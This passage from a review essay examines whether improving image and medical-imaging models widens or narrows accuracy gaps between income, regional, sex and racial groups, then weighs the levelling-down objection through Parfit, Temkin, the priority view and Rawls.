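| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 |

The three encoders trained by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern on DollarStreet, in a more controlled comparison because they had the same training data and differed only in size. Accuracy rose for all four income groups at each step up in size, and the gap grew both times. The poorest group's accuracy was already about a third, so a floor effect is a less likely explanation here than for the weakest models in the 2023 study.

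The gain for the poorest group is small, though, and could be due to chance. The published error rates are consistent with a test set of only about 1,080 photographs per income group. If so, the large model recognised the object in about 22 more photographs from the poorest homes than the small model did.

On GeoDE, by contrast, the same increase in size raised accuracy in all six regions and narrowed the gap from 4.4 points to 2.7. Accuracy started between 89% and 93%, which left the best-served region little room to improve. Africa's error rate stayed at about 1.7 times Europe's.

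Wang and colleagues emphasise that more varied training data reduces these gaps, but their evidence is mixed. When they increased the number of distinct training examples from one billion to 100 billion, the DollarStreet gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the small model, rose slightly for the medium one and hardly changed for the large one. The GeoDE gap narrowed at every model size, but the small model lost accuracy in every region.

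*DINOv3* compares three successive models, across which accuracy rose in every region and income group while the gaps narrowed. The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 19.7 points with SEERv2 to 15.7 with DINOv2 and 14.0 with DINOv3. Richards and colleagues had already found that a smaller version of DINOv2 had the lowest GeoDE gap of all their models, at 2.5 points, and suggested that its curated training data was the reason. But the three models in *DINOv3* also differ from one another in many ways, and the ratio of the poorest income group's error rate to the richest group's rose from SEERv2 to DINOv3.

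*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a newer version of the kind of encoder Wang and colleagues trained. One of the smaller models scored 54.2% on DollarStreet, up from 50.3% for its predecessor, and the gap between income groups narrowed slightly. Together, these results suggest that progress in image recognition can either widen or narrow regional and income gaps.

*AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) found that current chatbots were less accurate at identifying where a photograph was taken when the city was in a developing country. This is a different task from naming objects. The study also examines whether models name some regions too often. A model that defaults to rich cities when uncertain will get more photographs from those cities right, even if it recognises them no better.

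Some of the income gap depends on how people describe the object they are looking for. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) finds that CLIP is better at matching labels to images from richer homes. Adding an object's function to its name, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", made the model much better at finding the right images from poorer homes. This narrowed the gap without retraining, but not every group gained, because performance fell slightly elsewhere.

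## Domain generalisation in medical and face images

Medical imaging offers a closer test than photographs of household objects, because several studies train models in different ways on the same data and then test them on images from a new hospital or a new kind of camera. When accuracy rose for every group, the gap between groups widened about as often as it narrowed, and most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The most convincing case of a wider gap comes from models that outline part of the optic nerve in retinal images, where the more accurate a method was, the larger its gap between racial groups.

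### Ordinary training and seven alternatives

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL and three less common methods, RVP, IGA and MLDG. RVP penalises the standard deviation of the risks across training domains, whereas VREx penalises their variance. IGA favours models whose parameters would change in the same direction whichever domain they were trained on. MLDG simulates a shift by training on some of the domains and testing the result on another.

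Models that predict deaths in intensive care were trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, West and Northeast, then tested on data from hospitals in the South. Models that detect pneumonia were trained on X-rays taken in Boston and at Stanford, then tested on X-rays from Alicante in Spain.

The intensive care records had hardly any shift to overcome. Ordinary training on the other regions gave an AUC of 0.879 in the South, slightly better than the 0.852 from a model trained on Southern patients. On the Spanish X-rays, a local model reached 0.841 and ordinary training only 0.718. CORAL did best among the alternatives, with 0.756, and the others scored between 0.600 and 0.727.

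To study fairness, Zhang and colleagues removed patients from the datasets so that sex predicted the outcome differently in each place. In the altered Midwestern records, 80% of men and 5% of women died, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the altered Southern records. A model that associates being male with death therefore does well in training and badly in the test. They altered the X-rays similarly but less strongly, so that 20% of men and 2% of women had pneumonia in Boston, compared with 5% of both sexes in Alicante.

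The table shows each method's AUC on the test data and how many percentage points higher the true positive rate was for men than for women. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs. None of these models received the patient's sex as an input.

| Method | Intensive care AUC | Intensive care gap | X-ray AUC | X-ray gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.766 ± 0.013 | 24.9 ± 4.6 | 0.640 ± 0.032 | 31.0 ± 3.6 |
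| Group DRO | 0.776 ± 0.020 | 25.4 ± 7.2 | 0.648 ± 0.049 | 29.2 ± 3.5 |
| IRM | 0.760 ± 0.021 | 30.3 ± 9.3 | 0.605 ± 0.040 | 28.7 ± 5.0 |
| VREx | 0.757 ± 0.034 | 27.7 ± 3.8 | 0.640 ± 0.029 | 27.6 ± 4.5 |
| RVP | 0.750 ± 0.024 | 31.8 ± 4.0 | 0.622 ± 0.035 | 25.0 ± 5.8 |
| IGA | 0.782 ± 0.020 | 21.0 ± 9.0 | 0.571 ± 0.013 | 31.9 ± 5.5 |
| CORAL | 0.771 ± 0.033 | 32.3 ± 4.3 | 0.653 ± 0.034 | 34.2 ± 7.4 |
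| MLDG | 0.756 ± 0.020 | 32.0 ± 4.1 | 0.590 ± 0.085 | 15.8 ± 12.1 |

The gap between subgroups was wider than under ordinary training in eight of the fourteen cases and narrower in six. On the intensive care records, CORAL, RVP and MLDG each widened it by about seven points, roughly two and a half times the standard error, while the AUC barely changed. MLDG halved the gap on X-rays, but its AUC was lower. In intensive care, IGA had a slightly narrower gap and a slightly higher AUC than ordinary training, but the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

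CORAL had a slightly higher AUC than ordinary training on both datasets, and a wider gap between men and women on both. Scores may have risen for both sexes, but more for men, or they may have risen for men and fallen for women. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for men and women, so their results don't show which happened.

The methods should have done well here, because a model that ignored sex would have been both fairer and more accurate in the South. A trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore can't explain their failure. When the patient's sex was given as an input, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it even more. The gap rose to 53 points and the AUC fell to 0.652.

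Training locally didn't remove the gap either. A model trained on the altered Southern records reached an AUC of 0.886, but its true positive rate was 18 points higher for women than for men because it had learned the local shortcut, which had the opposite bias.

### Fairness at home and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of whether fairness carries over to new hospitals, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, twelve settings for each method and three random starting points. They tested the networks on X-rays pooled from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

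The methods included Group DRO and DANN, but with demographic groups instead of hospitals as the domains, so DANN was meant to remove information about patients' age, race or sex.

Yang and colleagues measured gaps between subgroups in the more dangerous type of error for each task. For the three tasks that involved detecting a particular condition, they used the share of sick patients the model missed. For the fourth, recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding, they used the false positive rate, because a false positive there means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong.

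On new images from Boston, the share of enlarged hearts that networks with ordinary training missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC on images from elsewhere, in all sixteen combinations of task and grouping. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere far less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the sixteen combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

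Without labelled data from the new hospital, a developer who uses the parity criterion will find it hard to know which model will have the smaller gap there. Picking the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital is sometimes worse than picking at random. A developer who looks only at average accuracy mostly avoids this problem.

### How a shift opens a gap

The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), shows how to trace a gap in a new place back to its parts. Let $E_g$ be the error rate of group $g$ at home and $E'_g$ its error rate in the new domain, under the same model. Then

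$$E'_1-E'_2=(E_1-E_2)+(E'_1-E_1)-(E'_2-E_2).$$

The accuracy gap in the new domain equals the gap in the training domain, plus the accuracy that group 1 loses in the shift, minus the accuracy that group 2 loses.

Yang and colleagues applied this to a network trained on Stanford X-rays to recognise images with no abnormal finding. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men were almost identical. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left women with a rate 3.2 points higher. (These figures add up exactly if women's rate at Stanford was 0.1 points above men's. The published difference is −0.1, which would give 3.0.)

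Both sexes did worse in Boston, so this is not a case where every group gained. The formula is also only arithmetic and doesn't explain why women were harmed more. The preprint reports that the model's threshold fell at a different point on the distribution of scores in Boston, which may help explain the difference. A new threshold might therefore remove some of the gap without retraining.

The decomposition helps predict what a domain generalisation method will do. Suppose a method undoes half the harm that the shift does to each group. In the Boston example, women's rate would rise by about 2 points and men's by 0.4, so the gap would be about half as wide. But some shifts harm the best-served group more, which narrows the gap by making the model bad for everyone. A method that repairs such a model will tend to bring the old gap back. The same method could therefore narrow the gap at one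 hospital and widen it at another, even if it repairs the same share of the damage for each group.

### Which models stayed fairest

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model when the only labelled data come from Boston. They first discarded models whose AUC in Boston was too far below the best ordinary model's. They then used each of eight rules to pick one model from the rest, and compared its gap on a test dataset from outside Boston with the smallest gap that any available model achieved on that dataset. They repeated this for 42 combinations of test dataset, task and grouping.

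It was better to choose the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics than the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers measured this information by freezing each network's features and training a simple classifier to predict, for example, a patient's race from them. Lower accuracy indicated that the features contained less of it. Among the six training methods, DANN, which is designed to remove such information, had the smallest gaps elsewhere on average.

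A likely reason is that the link between a demographic attribute and a disease differs between hospitals, so a model that relies on it will make different mistakes in each. In Boston, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples Yang and colleagues highlight.

The evidence for these rules is probably weaker than it looks. The published p-values are as small as $10^{-117}$, but the tests appear to treat 1,000 random resamples of the results as separate observations, when there were only 42 settings. The rules also select only for a small gap, so they don't show which model was most accurate for the worst-served group. In the no-finding task, models with smaller gaps in error rates in Boston differed more between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease.

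DANN was less successful in *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts* (Emran and Al Islam, 2026), which used data on 2,624 medical students, quarantined members of the public and psychiatric patients. The task was to rank people by how much a source of stress would raise their risk of deteriorating. DANN, CORAL and two other methods did not significantly outperform a model with no adaptation, and DANN had no consistent effect on the gaps between sexes or levels of education.

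This null result is little evidence about accuracy gaps, because Emran and Al Islam measured differences in the predicted effect of stress, and those differences could be real. The test on psychiatric patients was also faulty, since no patient could meet the definitions of both exposure and deterioration. Their version of DANN hid each person's cohort rather than their demographics, so the study doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues.

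### Training on synthetic images

Training on artificial images has given more encouraging results. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models to generate extra training images. Developers can request images of a particular condition in a particular group to fill gaps in the real data.

The chest X-ray models were trained on images from Stanford and tested on images from the National Institutes of Health. In relative terms, the synthetic images raised the average AUC by 5.2% and reduced the gap between the sexes by 44.6%.

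For skin conditions, they removed images from the training data until the smaller sex group had at most 100. Synthetic images then raised the share of high-risk cases, such as melanomas, that the model caught in an Australian test set. The relative improvement was 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. However, the diffusion model had been trained on unlabelled images from Australia, so this was closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation.

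By contrast, when Ktena and colleagues used conventional augmentation, combining several standard ways of distorting the skin images, the model caught more high-risk cases in every setting they tried, but the gap between the sexes widened.

These are averages and gaps, without a figure for each sex, but they still allow some conclusions. With two groups, let $s$ be the best-served group's share of the high-risk cases, $M$ the overall share of these cases that the model catches, and $W$, $B$ and $G$ the worst group's rate, the best group's rate and the gap. Then

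$$M=W+sG=B-(1-s)G.$$

The synthetic images raised $M$ and lowered $G$, so $W$ must have risen, meaning that they helped the worse-served sex (assuming the same sex stayed behind). Conventional augmentation raised both $M$ and $G$, so $B$ must have risen, meaning that it helped the better-served sex. It helped the other sex only if $M$ grew by more than $s$ times the increase in $G$, which may or may not have happened.

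Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, give results for each group. They trained an image generator on Boston X-rays and the matching radiology reports. For each report, they requested one X-ray of a man and one of a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups, and discarded images that didn't match the request. This gave about 565,000 synthetic X-rays, including 97,903 of Asian patients, compared with 2,452 real ones.

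Training a network first on the synthetic images and then on the 66,000 real X-rays worked best. Compared with training on the real X-rays alone, this raised AUC from 0.700 to 0.732 at Stanford, from 0.661 to 0.726 at the National Institutes of Health and from 0.721 to 0.781 in Alicante, none of which had supplied training images. Mixing real and synthetic images from the start worked about equally well at Stanford and less well at the other two.

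Moroianu and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by sex and age. All eight gained in all three places. Only Stanford had racial data, and all eight groups defined by sex and race there also gained. The gap in AUC between the best and worst groups narrowed in three of these four comparisons, but grew from 0.295 to 0.315 in Alicante.

In Alicante, the choice of measure matters again. The gap between groups in how often the model labelled sick patients as healthy narrowed from 60.3 points to 49.0, so by that measure the model that raised every group's AUC had also become fairer. But a developer who wanted only the smallest gaps of this kind between sex and age groups would choose networks trained only on synthetic images, which had a lower AUC than those that went on to train on real X-rays.

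### Retinal images from a new camera

*FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a study of eye images, is the best source of pairs of models to compare. It uses two kinds of image of the same patients' retinas, one from the three-dimensional scanners found in specialist clinics and the other from a scanning laser camera. It trains models on the first kind and tests them on the second. Since the patients are the same, differences between patients can't explain any change in the gap. However, training on only one kind of image makes this a narrower test than training on images from several hospitals.

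The two tasks each used 8,000 patients for training and 2,000 for testing. The first was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The second was to outline the central hollow, called the cup, and the surrounding rim of tissue at the spot where that nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use the relative size of the cup and rim to judge the risk of glaucoma. Outlines are scored by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. Scores are given here as percentages, so a perfect outline scores 100.

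The table shows the gap under ordinary training and under each domain generalisation method, for the cases where every group gained. Gaps in glaucoma detection are in hundredths of AUC, and gaps for outlines are in Dice points. G2DM aligns features across domains, GIN+IPA and AADG rely on augmentation, and DAFormer has its own network design, which partly accounts for its results.

| Task and method | Sex | Race | Ethnicity |
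|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, IRM | 0.2 → 0.7 | 4.4 → 0.9 | 3.8 → 11.9 |
| Glaucoma, G2DM | 0.2 → 0.9 | 4.4 → 1.9 | 3.8 → 1.4 |
| Cup, GIN+IPA | 1.8 → 1.2 | 3.7 → 3.2 | unclear |
| Cup, AADG | 1.8 → 0.4 | a group lost | a group lost |
| Cup, DAFormer | 1.8 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 3.8 | 2.3 → 0.0 |
| Rim, GIN+IPA | 2.1 → 0.9 | 2.7 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 3.5 |
| Rim, AADG | 2.1 → 0.0 | 2.7 → 5.1 | 1.1 → 2.9 |
| Rim, DAFormer | 2.1 → 1.4 | 2.7 → 5.8 | 1.1 → 1.8 |

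The table omits Group DRO because, under every grouping, at least one group lost accuracy. It also omits the versions to which Tian and colleagues added their own fairness component.

The entry marked "unclear" reflects a probable labelling error. In the outlining results under ordinary training, the score listed for Hispanic patients almost equals the overall score, although they make up under 4% of the sample. This suggests that the Hispanic and non-Hispanic labels are swapped. The labels seem correct for GIN+IPA's cup outlines, so one group may have lost accuracy there. In the other entries, both groups gained accuracy whether or not the labels are swapped.

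Every group gained in the remaining 21 cases. The gap widened by at least one point in six of them, narrowed by at least one point in seven and changed by less than a point in the other eight. Whether it widened or narrowed depended heavily on the task and the groups. All three outlining methods narrowed the gap between the sexes but widened the racial and ethnic gaps for the rim.

The rim results by race come closest to the invented hospital example at the start. Here are the Dice scores for each group:

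| Model | Asian | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 2.7 |
| GIN+IPA | 53.8 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 3.9 |
| AADG | 59.7 | 58.1 | 63.2 | 5.1 |
| DAFormer | 63.8 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 5.8 |

Every group's score rises at each step down the table, and so does the gap between groups. The worst-group criterion and the parity criterion therefore rank these four models in opposite orders. The ratio of the best group's score to the worst group's rises from 1.06 under ordinary training to 1.09 under DAFormer, so the relative gap between groups is also wider under DAFormer.

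### Repairing a model that fails for everyone

The decomposition above partly explains the largest increase in the table, from 3.8 to 11.9 points for glaucoma detection by ethnicity. On the images it was trained for, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.806 for non-Hispanic patients and 0.727 for Hispanic patients, a gap of 7.9 points. On the laser images, the gap was only 3.8 points because the model was almost useless for both groups, with AUCs of 0.539 and 0.501, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

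A method that recovered all the lost AUC would have restored the 7.9-point gap, so about half of the gap's increase under IRM would have happened even with full recovery. The rest arose because IRM recovered 52% of the lost AUC for non-Hispanic patients but only 25% for Hispanic patients. The same calculation explains much less of the racial gap for the rim, which was 3.0 points on the original kind of image and 5.8 under DAFormer.

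For ethnicity, IRM's AUCs are 0.677 and 0.558, and G2DM's are 0.616 and 0.602. G2DM does better for the worst-served group and has the smaller gap, but IRM has the higher average. For race, IRM has a higher AUC in all three groups and a smaller gap. A hospital's choice between them could therefore depend on whether it compares patients by ethnicity or by race.

Tian and colleagues combine accuracy and fairness in one number by dividing the overall score by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of the distances between each group's score and the overall score. This number can rise even when the gap widens. Under IRM, it rises from 0.517 to 0.601 for ethnicity, although the gap triples. IRM's overall AUC was 0.672, so $\Delta$ would have had to reach about 0.30 to cancel the improvement, and it was only 0.12. The measure therefore reflects average accuracy much more than the parity criterion.

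### How many of the changes could be chance

Tian and colleagues don't give margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated from the number of patients. About 80 of the 2,000 test patients in the glaucoma task were Hispanic. If half of them had glaucoma, the AUC for this group has a standard error of more than six points under either model. Moroianu and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals for each gap, so a margin for the change in the gap can be estimated.

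The table below covers the main cases where every group gained. The margin for the rim is based on an assumed standard deviation of 15 points in individual patients' scores. All the margins are calculated as if the two models' errors were unrelated, so they are probably too wide to the extent that both models do badly on the same patients.

| Method and test data | Groups | Gap before → after | Change, with 95% margin |
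|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer, rim | Race | 2.7 → 5.8 | +3.1 ± 2.6 |
| IRM, glaucoma | Ethnicity | 3.8 → 11.9 | +8.1 ± 18 |
| G2DM, glaucoma | Ethnicity | 3.8 → 1.4 | −2.4 ± 18 |
| Synthetic X-rays, Alicante | Sex and age | 29.5 → 31.5 | +2.0 ± 4.5 |
| Synthetic X-rays, National Institutes of Health | Sex and age | 21.0 → 16.8 | −4.2 ± 4.9 |
| Synthetic X-rays, Stanford | Sex and age | 11.4 → 8.5 | −2.9 ± 2.2 |
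| Synthetic X-rays, Stanford | Sex and race | 5.1 → 3.8 | −1.3 ± 2.9 |

Only two of the seven changes in the gap are larger than their margins, one a widening and the other a narrowing. Even the rim result needs some caution, because it is the largest increase among many outlining results, and training the same networks again could give somewhat different gaps. The result is supported by the fact that all three methods moved the gap in the same direction.

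For face images, the closest evidence is still the study of deep ensembles by Schweighofer and colleagues. Its results on faces from new sources were as mixed as those on medical images.

Larger test sets would help more than new methods. If Tian and colleagues had tested their glaucoma models on 2,000 Hispanic patients instead of about 80, the margin of error would have been about 5 points instead of 18, small enough to tell whether IRM really widened the gap by 8 points.

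## The levelling-down objection and the case for ignoring the gap

For models that outline the rim of the optic nerve, the parity criterion ranks ordinary training above three methods that each scored higher for Asian, Black and White patients. The best-known argument against such a ranking is the levelling-down objection, which comes from a debate in moral philosophy about whether inequality is bad in itself or only when it harms someone.

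### Parfit's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). He aims it at telic egalitarians, who believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, quite apart from effects such as envy or loss of self-respect. If they are right, ending an inequality is always good in at least one way, however it happens. Suppose half the population can see and half are blind. Blinding the sighted would end the inequality, so on their view it would make things better in one way, although the blind would gain nothing. Parfit suggests that we may find this impossible to believe.

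He does not object to every loss for the better-off. He also imagines a world where everyone has a twin and one twin in each pair is born blind. He is inclined to think that a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted twin to the blind twin would be justified, since the blind would gain their sight.

A telic egalitarian can agree that blinding the sighted would be wrong overall, because equality need not be the only thing that matters. The objection is that blinding them would not be good in any way. To set aside the wrongness of the act, Parfit also describes a natural disaster that strips better-off people of their extra resources and helps no one. Telic egalitarians must say that this disaster, too, would be good in one way.

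The new pneumonia model is right for 88% of men and 78% of women. Suppose a software fault lowers its accuracy for men to 78% and doesn't affect women. The gap falls from ten points to zero, but the model misdiagnoses 100 more men in every 1,000, and no woman is better off. Anyone who thinks accuracy gaps are bad in themselves has to say the fault did some good.

Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection. They think people should sometimes aim for equality for reasons of justice, not because an equal outcome is better. They can therefore hold that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. But in Parfit's view, they cannot criticise inequalities that nobody produced or could have prevented.

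### The argument for the new model

The old model was right for 80% of men and 74% of women. The case for replacing it and ignoring the wider gap has three premises:

1. The new model serves every group better.
2. What serves everyone better is worse for no one.
3. One outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone.

If all three premises are true, the wider gap does not make the new model worse in any respect. This conclusion is stronger than saying that the extra correct diagnoses outweigh the gap, which would still count the gap against the model. But the first premise is about groups and the other two are about people, so the argument needs a step connecting them.

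### Gains for groups and gains for people

A group's accuracy can rise while the new model gets some of its members wrong whom the old model got right. Here is one way that accuracy for 1,000 women could rise from 74% to 78%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 680 | 60 | 740 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The new model corrects 100 diagnoses and spoils 60. The two accuracy figures show only the difference of 40, so the number of spoiled diagnoses could be anything from 0 to 220. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 163. Readers can't work out the number from studies that report only each group's accuracy, though any researcher who tests both models on the same patients could count it.

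So although every group gains, the new model is almost certainly worse for someone. The argument therefore fails if taken literally, but its defenders can restate it in terms of expected outcomes. Before her X-ray, a woman who knows only these figures has a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis under the new model and a 74% chance under the old one. Every patient's prospects are better in this sense with the new model.

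This repair is reasonable, because a hospital has to choose a model before anyone knows whom it will misdiagnose, and medicine could hardly ever improve if a few unlucky patients were enough to block a change. But a model usually gives the same answer each time it reads the same image, so a patient's "chance" of a correct diagnosis reflects what people don't yet know about her and changes as they learn more. Suppose half the women are over 60, and a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 92% for younger women but lowers it from 68% to 64% for older ones. The average for all women would still rise from 74% to 78%, but a woman of 70 who knew these figures would prefer the old model.

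The first premise also assumes that higher accuracy means better service. Imagine that 100 of the 1,000 women have pneumonia. The old model misses 30 of them and raises 230 false alarms, while the new one misses 40 and raises 180. Accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, yet ten more sick women go home without treatment. If a missed case is more than five times as harmful as a false alarm, the new model serves women worse. (Better accuracy for others can also harm a person who competes with them for a fixed number of places.)

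The argument is therefore safest when accuracy also rises within finer groups and the more harmful kind of mistake becomes less common. Even then, its third premise has to be that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless somebody's prospects were worse.

### Whether an outcome can be worse but worse for no one

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin calls the third premise the Slogan. He thinks the levelling-down objection gets most of its force from the Slogan, which he argues is false.

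One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit's earlier work on future generations. A generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or save resources and have different children a few years later. If it uses up the resources, its children have worse lives than the later children would have had, but they would not have been better off under the other policy, because they would never have existed. The wasteful policy seems worse although it is worse for no one. The Slogan therefore has exceptions, but perhaps only where a choice affects who will exist, and a hospital's choice of model is not mainly a choice of that kind.

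His other main example, which avoids this limitation, compares two afterlives. In one, saints and sinners fare as they deserve. In the other, the saints fare just as well, and the sinners fare better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, but Temkin thinks it is worse in at least one respect, because it is unjust for mass murderers to do better than saints.

The philosopher John Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, since suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin finds this hard to believe if the saints never learn of the sinners' good fortune, or are pleased about it. He also considers a case with only sinners, who fare better than even saints would deserve to. He still sees an injustice, and it is surely not bad for the sinners. Broome sees no injustice here because he thinks desert only concerns how people should fare relative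 to one another. Temkin answers that most people want the guilty to be punished, but not excessively, and that neither demand is purely about comparisons.

Someone could save the Slogan by claiming that injustice is always bad for its victims, but an egalitarian could then claim the same about inequality. If receiving a less accurate diagnosis than men is bad for women in itself, whether or not they know about it, then a model that improves women's diagnoses but widens the gap is worse for them in one respect. The second premise is then false, and the Slogan no longer shows that the wider gap is harmless. Parfit rejects this view of people's interests. He thinks that, on every plausible theory of what is good for a person, it would not be better for him if some people he has never heard of were as badly off as he is.

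Temkin seems right that the Slogan isn't self-evident. What is good for each person and what makes an outcome good are different questions, and the Slogan rests on the unargued assumption that the first settles the second. But his examples do not establish that equality is valuable, because they are about desert, and patients do not deserve accurate diagnoses to different degrees.

Parfit and Temkin disagree about how much of the objection survives without the Slogan. Temkin thinks people who still reject the value of equality are only repeating their opinion, since "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". Parfit also doubts the Slogan, but he finds the objection more forceful and calls it powerful though not decisive. The software fault supports Parfit. It is hard to find anything good in 100 extra wrong diagnoses, and this reaction doesn't seem to depend on a general theory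 about when outcomes can be worse. But it is a judgement about one case, and people who believe unfairness is bad in itself can reasonably disagree.

### Equality as one value among several

Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He thinks other values matter more in this case, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted. He also doesn't think equality is unusual in this way. If utility were the only value, it would be right to torture an innocent person to give enough other people a tiny benefit, but almost nobody concludes from this that utility is worthless.

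On this pluralist view, the new model's wider gap counts against it, but egalitarians disagree about how much. Those Parfit calls strong egalitarians think that greater inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for no one. Moderate egalitarians deny this, but still think that inequality can outweigh a larger total benefit when the worse-off lose. If everyone starts at a welfare level of 100, a moderate would welcome a change that raised half of them to 200, but might reject one that also lowered the rest to 70, although the gains are more than three times the losses.

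A critic might call the moderate position empty, because it never counts inequality as bad enough to outweigh a gain that leaves nobody worse off. Parfit answers that benefits and inequality grow together in such cases. If half the population rises from 100 to 101, both the gain and the new inequality are small, and if they rise to 200, both are large. It would then be no accident that the gain always outweighs the inequality.

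This answer is less secure if inequality is measured by the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 95% for a group that makes up 1% of patients, while accuracy for the other 99% stays at 80% in some groups and 74% in others. The gap grows from 6 points to 21, but average accuracy rises by only 0.15 points. Parfit, who credits a similar example to Shelly Kagan, responds that more plausible measures compare each person with the average, or with everyone who is better off, and that inequality would hardly increase by those measures. The example therefore gives more reason to doubt the gap as a measure than to deny 1% of patients a better diagnosis.

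In the pneumonia example, women gain as well as men, so a moderate egalitarian would choose the new model. Only a strong egalitarian could reject it because of the gap alone. That position is demanding, because if each point of gap carried a fixed penalty large enough to rule out the new model, the same penalty would also favour making men's diagnoses worse for nobody's benefit. Temkin's reply therefore supports regretting the gap but gives the hospital little reason to turn down the new model.

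### What the priority view implies

On the priority view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, and differences between people don't matter in themselves. Parfit gives the analogy of people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe than people below them but would find it just as hard if nobody were below. In the same way, a badly off person's needs are urgent because of how badly off she is, not because others have more.

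The priority view therefore favours the new model without reservation. Both groups' gains count in its favour, and the gap doesn't count against it.

The priority view doesn't necessarily support the worst-group criterion, because it gives extra but not unlimited weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a third model is right for 95% of men and 77% of women. The worst-group criterion ranks the new model higher because it is right for 78% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, the priority view would favour the third model unless a correct diagnosis for a woman counted more than seven times as much as one for a man.

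There is also little reason to think it would count for more. The priority view is about how well off people are, either at the time or over their whole lives. A man and a woman who are equally ill, and equally fortunate in the rest of their lives, are equally badly off if a model misses their pneumonia, whatever their groups' accuracy rates. Priority therefore goes to patients who are sicker, poorer or otherwise worse off, and these may not be the patients whose X-rays a model reads worst. The worst-group criterion fits better if priority depends on each patient's prospects before the diagnosis, since women's prospects are worse.

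Temkin raises a further difficulty for anyone who adopts the priority view to escape the levelling-down objection. Following an argument by Ingmar Persson, he imagines a choice between giving a benefit to a worse-off person and giving an equal benefit to a better-off person. Prioritarians say the outcome is better if the worse-off person gets it, so they, too, think that how good an outcome is depends on more than how much it benefits people. The priority view still avoids the objection, because it implies that levelling down is not good in any way. But its supporters can't consistently defend it by saying that nothing matters morally except benefits and harms to individuals.

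### Rawls's difference principle

Computer scientists often call the worst-group criterion "Rawlsian", after the difference principle that Rawls (1999) proposed for social and economic inequalities in *A Theory of Justice*. Under this principle, better prospects for people in favoured positions are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. For example, higher incomes for entrepreneurs can be just if they lead entrepreneurs to invest in ways that raise workers' wages.

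The principle seems to approve of the new model, because women do better under it. But the rule can be read in two ways. One reading allows an inequality only if it contributes to the gain of the worst-off group. The other allows it as long as it doesn't reduce what that group could have had. To see the difference, suppose the hospital can also use the new model for women and the old one for men:

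| Option | Men (%) | Women (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model for everyone | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| New model for women, old model for men | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| New model for everyone | 88 | 78 | 10 |

If the hospital can't use different models for men and women, it can avoid the ten-point gap only by going back to the old model, which is worse for women. Both readings therefore permit the wider gap. If the hospital can use different models, the men's eight extra points do nothing for women, and only the stricter reading would rule out the new model for men.

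Parfit finds support for both readings in Rawls. The stricter reading fits Rawls's statement that an equal distribution is preferable unless another one makes both people better off, and the more permissive reading fits his statement that his principle is compatible with efficiency. His diagram implies a third answer, that the two distributions are equally good. Rawls may not have noticed the conflict because he usually assumed that prospects are "close-knit", meaning that one group's prospects can't change without changing everyone else's, so an inequality that doesn't help the worst-off group must harm it.

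For cases where this assumption fails, Rawls gives a fuller version of the principle that puts the worst-off group first, then the second worst-off, and so on, like the lexicographically fair models of Diana and colleagues. Under this version, the new model should be used for everyone. Parfit thinks this is Rawls's real view, because it follows from Rawls's main argument, which is about what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A person who didn't know whether they were a man or a woman would have no reason to refuse the men's extra eight points, since they might be a man.

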